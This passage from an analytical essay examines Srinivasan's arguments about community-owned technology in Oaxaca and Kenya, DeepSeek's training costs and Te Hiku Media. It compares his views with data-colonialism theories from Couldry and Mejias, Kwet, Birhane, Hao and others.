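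Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued in a 2019 critique that the study leaves out the small businesses that fail or drive others out, the debts that people run up through easy mobile credit, and the profits that go to foreign shareholders. The first two objections could change the poverty estimate. The third can't, because a household can escape poverty while Vodafone makes money, but it bears on Srinivasan's question of who profits. In *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah*, Mkalama and Ragnet (2025) credit M-PESA with revolutionising financial inclusion, but similarly complain that later lending apps such as Tala and Branch use Kenyans' transaction data to make profits that mostly go abroad.

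### Printers and maps

Srinivasan's other, much smaller Kenyan example is African Born 3D (AB3D), a Nairobi company that builds 3D printers partly from discarded electronics and sells them for a fraction of the price of comparable Western models. He says they often outperform Western and Chinese printers because their makers know local conditions. That's plausible for ease of repair and coping with power cuts but less so for precision, and he offers no test results. The supply of parts also depends on what richer countries throw away.

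The mapping tools come from Digital Democracy, an American non-profit now called Awana Digital. UCLA listed Srinivasan as a member of the non-profit's board in early 2025. Its free app lets people in places such as the Ecuadorian Amazon record rivers, hunting grounds and oil spills on their phones without an internet connection, then copy the data directly from one phone to another. Outside engineers still maintain the software, but a community can keep its map off anyone else's server. This is close to what Srinivasan wanted for the Zuni catalogue, and it's a good example of his idea that design can follow a community's rules about who may see what.

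### Whether the model carries over to AI

A village that can afford a base station still can't afford the computing power to train a leading AI model. Srinivasan thought he saw a way round this in DeepSeek's cheap model of early 2025, which competed with OpenAI's. "Basically, for six million dollars, they were able to develop a large language model", he told Democracy Now!, compared with the hundreds of billions planned for Stargate, the American data-centre project. He credited the open-source community.

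The six million covers only the final training of one DeepSeek model, V3. The company's technical report gives a figure of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek explicitly left out its earlier research and experiments, and the figure doesn't include the cost of buying the chips or running the model for users. Srinivasan was comparing the rent for one training run with a budget for building data centres over several years. That rent is still nearly 190 times what Talea voted to spend on its phone network.

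Srinivasan was right that DeepSeek achieved more with fewer resources and that openness matters. The company published its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so others can run and adapt the model without paying to train it. But although DeepSeek is cheaper, it is not community-owned. A Chinese hedge fund financed it, and its users had no more say in its design than ChatGPT's users had in ChatGPT's.

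Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, is a better case, cited by other writers including the journalist Karen Hao. The station wanted software to transcribe its archive of native speakers. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences, and in ten days about 2,500 people gave it some 310 hours of labelled speech. It trained a speech recogniser on these recordings and kept control of the data under a licence based on the Māori idea of guardianship. It has turned down companies that wanted to buy the recordings.

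This was possible because speech recognition for one language needs far less computing power than a general chatbot, and because Te Hiku could build on open-source software from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Te Hiku later got a government research grant of NZ$13 million over seven years, which few communities in the Global South could expect. But Te Hiku could not stop others from using Māori speech. When OpenAI released its Whisper speech model in 2022, Te Hiku's staff criticised the company for training it on Māori audio collected from the web.

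The part of Srinivasan's model that TIC has moved towards is probably the part that carries over. A community can collect its own data and adapt a model that somebody else paid to train, much as the nodes sell service over Altán's antennas. The community would still depend on whoever provides the model and the computers. Mkalama and Ragnet report that Kenyan developers often have to run their models on cloud servers in Europe or North America, and that three American companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. They suggest that Kenya could pay for data centres the way it paid for its fibre-optic cables, with local industry, multinationals and the government as joint investors. Those data centres would be national infrastructure, too large for any village assembly to manage alone.

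### Romanticising scarcity

Readers could object that Srinivasan romanticizes scarcity in all these stories. He answered that objection in a CBC radio interview, quoted in Moguldom's *Move over, Silicon Valley*, saying "I'm not trying to exoticize this". He argued, as he had to Jenkins two years earlier, that constraints make people inventive.

It is reasonable to say that some inventions come from scarcity. Talea built a phone network because no company would. But Srinivasan's examples can't show that scarcity generally helps, because he picked them for having worked. There must have been many more villages that had no phone service and built nothing. Money also mattered in every case, whether from a municipal budget, an aid department or a research grant.

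His prose sometimes weakens his reply. He explains TIC with images of plants' underground stems, networks of fungi and the snail shells of the Zapatista rebels in neighbouring Chiapas. González describes the same network through petitions, a budget vote, accusations about money and a wish for faster phones. Both accounts can be true, but González's better explains why people left.

In 2017 Lovink asked whether the people in Srinivasan's first book might have opinions and desires that are "too ordinary" for their visitors. In Talea, most of them wanted mobile data. The people who run TIC's nodes have a similar problem with their customers today. Elyaneth Martínez, a member of the Crisalium node, says in Sursiendo's *Telefonía con colores humanos* (2026), the Spanish original of APC's report, that customers are sometimes used to round-the-clock service. Part of the job, she says, is explaining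 that human beings run this one.

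## How his view compares with data-colonialism scholarship

Srinivasan mostly avoids the word "colonial", but many scholars who study the same companies have built theories around the term. They disagree about what the companies take, from whom, and whether the term applies literally. He sides with different theorists on different questions, so he doesn't fit clearly inside or outside the group.

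### The theories

The best-known theory of data colonialism comes from Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego. They published a first version in *Data colonialism* (2018) and expanded it the next year into a book, *The Costs of Connection*. In the book, as quoted in LSE's review, they define data colonialism as "the appropriation of human life" for a continuous supply of data.

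In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) side with later historians who argue that slavery and the plantation were central to industrial capitalism, whereas Marx treated colonial plunder as a "primitive" stage that came before capitalism proper. They infer that a new seizure of resources could prepare the way for a new form of capitalism, and they think this seizure is under way, with data in the place of land. They mean "data colonialism" literally, although Jim Thatcher and two colleagues introduced the term in 2016 as a metaphor. In 2024, the year of their second book, *Data Grab*, they told D'Alton that data colonialism was "a new attempt to seize the world's resources for the benefit of elites".

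Michael Kwet's theory of digital colonialism is more about ownership. Using South Africa as his case, Kwet (2019) argued in *Digital Colonialism* that American companies control the software, hardware and network connections on which everything else runs, so they can charge rent for these and watch what people do with them. His later essay for the Transnational Institute, also called *Digital colonialism*, describes how this works in schools. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments and proposed to collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", which meant following pupils into adulthood if they kept their Office accounts.

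Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, argues that corporations now drive colonialism as governments once did, using algorithms where governments used force. In 2016 Facebook announced that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent. She also thinks imported tools often solve the wrong problem. She cites research on breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger than in rich countries and often arrive with advanced disease. Mammograms do little to reduce deaths there, and examination by hand serves women better. Srinivasan makes a similar point about museum catalogues, since in both cases the designers treated their own circumstances as the standard.

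*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) comes partly from inside the industry, since Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It applies the milder idea of coloniality to five areas, including low-paid data labelling and the testing of unfinished software on people with weak legal protection. As an example of such testing, the paper says that the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. The Kenyan election doesn't fit this account well, because it came after the 2016 American and British votes that made the company notorious.

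The journalist Karen Hao brought the argument to a wider public with *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI. Ahead of India's AI summit in 2026, she told the AI Now Institute that the way Silicon Valley develops AI is "pretty much how empires of old operated". She argues that the companies take land, labour and data, control what scientists find out about AI, and present themselves as the good empire that must win before a bad one does.

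| | What companies take | From whom | What "colonial" means | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan | Data, labour, minerals, a say in design | Particular communities at first, later almost everyone online | Mostly an attitude; he avoids the word | A second centre of power |
| Couldry and Mejias | Data from all of life | Everyone, but the South suffers most | A literal new stage of colonialism | A second centre of power |
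| Kwet | Rent, data, labour, minerals, control of infrastructure | The South | A literal continuation of empire | Far behind the United States |
| Birhane | Data, financial profits, room for local software | Africa | A close parallel, with companies in charge | Barely discussed |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Data, labour, a say in the rules | Marginalised people in any country | Power that outlasted colonial rule | One of two powers on which others may depend |
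| Hao | Data, labour, land, minerals | The global majority | A close parallel with old empires | Can compete in large-scale AI, like the United States |

These writers often cite one another. Birhane cites Kwet and Hao, Mohamed and colleagues build on Couldry and Mejias, and Couldry and Mejias discuss both Kwet and Mohamed. Birhane does not cite Srinivasan. The earliest work Couldry and Mejias found linking computing and colonialism is a 2010 conference paper on "postcolonial computing", published a year after Srinivasan and his colleagues' article on museum catalogues. Srinivasan's connection to the group seems to be through Latin American theory instead. Mohamed and colleagues draw on Walter Mignolo, with whom Srinivasan says he is in regular dialogue.

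### Everyone, or the South?

Couldry and Mejias don't restrict data colonialism to poor countries. Mirca Madianou's theory of "technocolonialism" concerns humanitarian aid and refugees, and they criticise it for leaving unclear whether it covers taking data from disadvantaged people in rich countries. But they don't think everyone suffers equally. In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian quotes their prediction that the new colonialism will settle over "the 500-year-old map of historical colonialism".

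Couldry and Mejias apply one theory to everybody, while Srinivasan's first book starts with particular places, such as a museum in New Mexico or a village in Oaxaca. By 2019 this difference in scope had mostly gone. Li (2019) reports in *Professor discusses his new book which explores modern internet use* that Srinivasan said everyone with some connection to digital technology is a subject of *Beyond the Valley*. His method still differs from theirs, because he collects cases and draws a general lesson from them.

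Meta earns by far the most per user in North America, which fits the universal theory better than one about the South alone. It also makes the word "colonial" look odd. If companies colonise people by turning their lives into profit, then Americans and Canadians are the most thoroughly colonised people. Couldry and Mejias could reasonably reply that the harm lies in losing power over one's own life, which revenue doesn't measure, but then they can't use the amount of profit as evidence for the theory.

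Kwet gives a better figure for the South. In the Mail & Guardian's *Break the hold of digital colonialism* (2018), he cited a report that Google took 70 percent of South African online advertising and social media, led by Facebook, took another 12 percent. The country's major media groups got 8 percent. Local newspapers may be unable to afford losing a market that adds little to an American company's revenue. Srinivasan's complaint about income would be stronger if he measured what the platforms cost local businesses. The shares alone don't prove the loss, though, since some of Google's advertisers would never have bought space in a newspaper.

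On labour and minerals, Srinivasan is closer to Kwet and Hao than to Couldry and Mejias, who put data first. Kwet notes that Congo supplies more than 70 percent of the world's cobalt, and that a content moderator in India may earn as little as $3,500 a year. Low wages and mineral exports existed long before the platforms, so Kwet connects them to digital colonialism through control of the supply chain. Apple owns the designs and the brand, which lets it dictate terms to the firms that mine, make chips and assemble phones.

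Birhane disagrees with Srinivasan most sharply over M-PESA. He presents it as African innovation, while she treats its operator, Safaricom, as a case of extraction and cites a 2019 profit of $620 million that went into dividends. She argues that financial technology makes money by keeping poor people in debt. But her evidence on Safaricom concerns ownership and dividends, and a service for sending money doesn't by itself put anyone in debt. Her argument is a much better fit for the lending apps she also discusses.

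She is also more critical of African technologists than he is. She thinks start-ups in Lagos, Nairobi and Addis Ababa can be just as quick as Californian ones to reduce a social problem to what they can measure. Her example from Johannesburg is Vumacam, a surveillance company whose cameras tend to flag Black manual workers as suspicious. Local ownership, Srinivasan's usual answer, would not satisfy her. She welcomes some local technology, such as a Kenyan team's model for spotting disease in cassava plants, but she judges it by whom it helps.

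### China, business and the way out

Srinivasan counts Beijing and Shanghai among the centres of technological power, and Couldry and Mejias fault Kwet for saying little about Chinese companies in Africa. Kwet thinks it is misleading to describe the United States and China as equal empires. He cites the economist Sean Starrs, who found that among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, American firms took 76 percent of profits in software and IT services and Chinese firms took 10 percent. Kwet grants some exceptions, including Huawei's 5G equipment and TikTok. Srinivasan's view has probably aged better, however, because Kwet's figures predate DeepSeek's low-cost model and profit is a poor measure of influence for a company that gives away its model's weights.

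Kwet and Srinivasan also differ over business. Srinivasan told Li that his book asks how technology can support business interests, "but not at the cost of everything else". Kwet wants movements "willing to confront capitalism and authoritarianism". In *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt*, Kwet (2022) criticises the "reformist orientation" of the American backlash against technology companies and calls for a socialist "Digital Tech Deal". Srinivasan worked for Sanders and Biden, and now works with state legislators, on roughly the kind of reform Kwet finds inadequate.

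Kwet and Srinivasan want similar things for users, though. In 2019 Kwet proposed decentralised technology under people's direct control, which could describe the Oaxaca networks. They disagree on whether large companies can have a place alongside such technology. Birhane is closer to Srinivasan on this, because she rejects the technology monopolies' business model without rejecting AI, or even Western AI.

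Kwet also points out a problem with putting hope in open-source software, as Srinivasan did when he praised DeepSeek. An open licence lets people study and change a program, but they have no control over the copy they are using if it runs on a company's cloud servers.

Mohamed and colleagues want AI researchers to question their own assumptions and to practise "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre learn from those at the edges. This is very close to Srinivasan's advice to engineers. Khan (2025), in *From AI colonialism to co-creation*, also calls for "co-creation" with communities. Couldry and Mejias list six tasks. Two of these, rethinking what data is for and naming other views of the world, are harder to turn into a project.

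Hao gives the most practical advice. She says countries other than the United States and China should stop trying to compete on large models and build small ones for their own needs. She admires Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser and the African research groups Masakhane and Deep Learning Indaba. She understands why poor governments offer their data, minerals and workers in return for a say, but thinks they give up more power by doing so. Srinivasan drew a different lesson from DeepSeek, that a large model needn't cost so much. Hao's approach is much cheaper, but her examples are tasks like transcribing speech and managing an electricity grid. A country that followed her advice would still have to get general-purpose AI from someone else or do without it.

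Srinivasan avoids the phrase "digital colonialism" partly because, he said, it gives no "pathway out". That reason looks weak, given the many remedies on offer. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks the phrase does offer a way out. In *Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism*, he argues that anyone who uses the word "colonialism" should study how colonised people resisted. His model is Gandhi's spinning wheel. By making their own cloth, Indians defied the British textile monopoly and practised running their own affairs. Schneider's digital equivalent is a "governable stack", a set of tools that its users control and run democratically.

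### Objections to the comparison

Woudhuysen (2016), in *No, Facebook isn't the British Raj*, made the bluntest objection to the colonial comparison. He was answering Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, who had described Free Basics as digital colonialism. Woudhuysen wrote that Britain had denied Indians the right to govern themselves, and that the comparison insulted the millions who starved under British rule during the Second World War. He was writing just after India's regulator banned Free Basics, which strengthens his point because Indians under the Raj had no such power over the British.

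Some people who accept the comparison share the worry. Schneider quotes Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's statement that "decolonization is not a metaphor", and he warns against applying the language of military conquest too quickly to data collection. Birhane concedes that the new control doesn't rely on brute force. Hao and Kwet can point to physical and psychological harm in mines and among social media moderators. But cobalt also goes into car batteries, so cruelty in the mines is weak evidence about data collection.

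Couldry and Mejias's view is the most vulnerable here, because they put the taking of data on a par with the seizure of land. A farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, but people can still send messages when Facebook records them. The best reply is that people lose control over what others do with the record. Schneider, drawing on Couldry and Mejias, notes that a user may be able to delete her own data, but only the company can build products from everybody's data together. Users do lose power this way, but the loss seems closer to lacking a right than to having land taken.

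Little of this applies to Srinivasan. He used "coloniality" about the Zuni, whom Spain and then the United States did colonise, and otherwise he has applied the word mostly to a patronising attitude.

Others object that the comparison turns people into victims. Couldry and Mejias report that Antonio Casilli, a scholar of digital labour, complains that crude versions of it place formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency". Arora makes a related case to the industry in *Tech companies underestimate the power of the global South*. She writes that the South is more than a source of data for AI, and that its young users want to shape technology "not just as consumers but as creators". She points to India's public digital infrastructure, which lets entrepreneurs build services outside the Apple and Google duopoly.

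The charge of victimhood has a good reply. NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics* quotes Nothias, the historian of Free Basics, as saying that activists from the Global South developed these ideas before academics did. Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run Te Hiku Media, call data "the last frontier of colonization" themselves, which makes it odd to claim that the phrase denies their agency. Mejias said in ASA SKAT's *Q&A with Ulises A. Mejias, co-author of Data Grab* (2025) that coming from Mexico profoundly shaped his understanding of colonialism. Still, activists and professors don't speak for every user, and Nilekani may have had commercial reasons for wanting Facebook kept out.

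Srinivasan agrees with Arora that people in the South are creators, and his whole case depends on it. But he gives people most credit when they design or own a system. The villagers of Talea who left their own network for Movistar's mobile data also made a choice, and it's hard to describe it in his terms except as a defeat. Arora also criticises "the myth of the local", but she is objecting to companies that treat their familiar Western surroundings as a template for everyone, not to village networks. Her examples of Southern invention are mostly national in scale, while his, apart from M-PESA, tend to be small, so a reader of his work could conclude that the South is good mainly at modest technology.

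Slobodian complains of bad history. Empires seldom ruled by force from the centre alone. They depended on local intermediaries, or "compradors", who traded or governed on their behalf and benefited from it. These intermediaries have modern successors. The Berkman Klein Center quotes the scholar Paola Ricaurte as saying that the government helped technology companies in Mexico get free land, and that nobody has asked the companies for an environmental impact assessment.

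He adds that users get pleasure from their phones, and that more than half of Americans own a stake in the big technology companies, often through a pension. These Americans profit slightly from their own data. This complicates Couldry and Mejias's argument when they apply it to everyone, but it matters less in countries where few people have such pensions.

Slobodian favours stronger states, citing Brazil's legal fight with Elon Musk's X and its push for data centres at home. Srinivasan's work is weaker here because his best stories are about companies and communities, with governments in the background. Yet national regulators stopped Free Basics in India and licensed the Oaxaca networks. Slobodian recognises the risk in his proposal, since China has gone furthest in this direction and has used the same controls to suppress dissent.

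### Schneider's review

Before he wrote about governable stacks, Schneider reviewed Srinivasan's *Beyond the Valley* in 2019. Srinivasan had interviewed him for the book. Schneider welcomed its aim but counted fewer than 100 of its more than 300 pages on international examples. He wrote that the first 16 of its 25 chapters are a largely American critique that would not surprise readers of the New York Times opinion pages. He also thought that Srinivasan left "theoretical acuity, narrative depth and sophisticated proposals" to others.

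Couldry and Mejias explain how taking data might change capitalism, and Kwet identifies the layers of technology that a country would have to control to be independent. Srinivasan has no comparable account of whether and how unequal access, lost income and imposed design produce one another. His most original idea, the fluid ontology, comes from his earlier work with museums.

Length also matters, because an author who wants engineers to learn from Africa and Latin America needs to describe what people there built, who paid for it and what went wrong. Srinivasan's chapters on Oaxaca and Kenya would have been more useful with that detail, even if some of it weakened his story.

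Schneider's complaint about proposals is less fair, at least by the standard of his own later article. He admits there that critics have explained what is wrong with digital colonialism much more fully than how to resist it. He then describes the governable stack at his university laboratory. Most students had little part in its decisions, the software ran on a distant company's servers, and the glitches often seemed to remind them why they preferred the big platforms. The article doesn't cite Srinivasan, although the villages in Oaxaca had by then been running something close to a governable stack for years. The one in Talea had lost most of its users for a similar reason.
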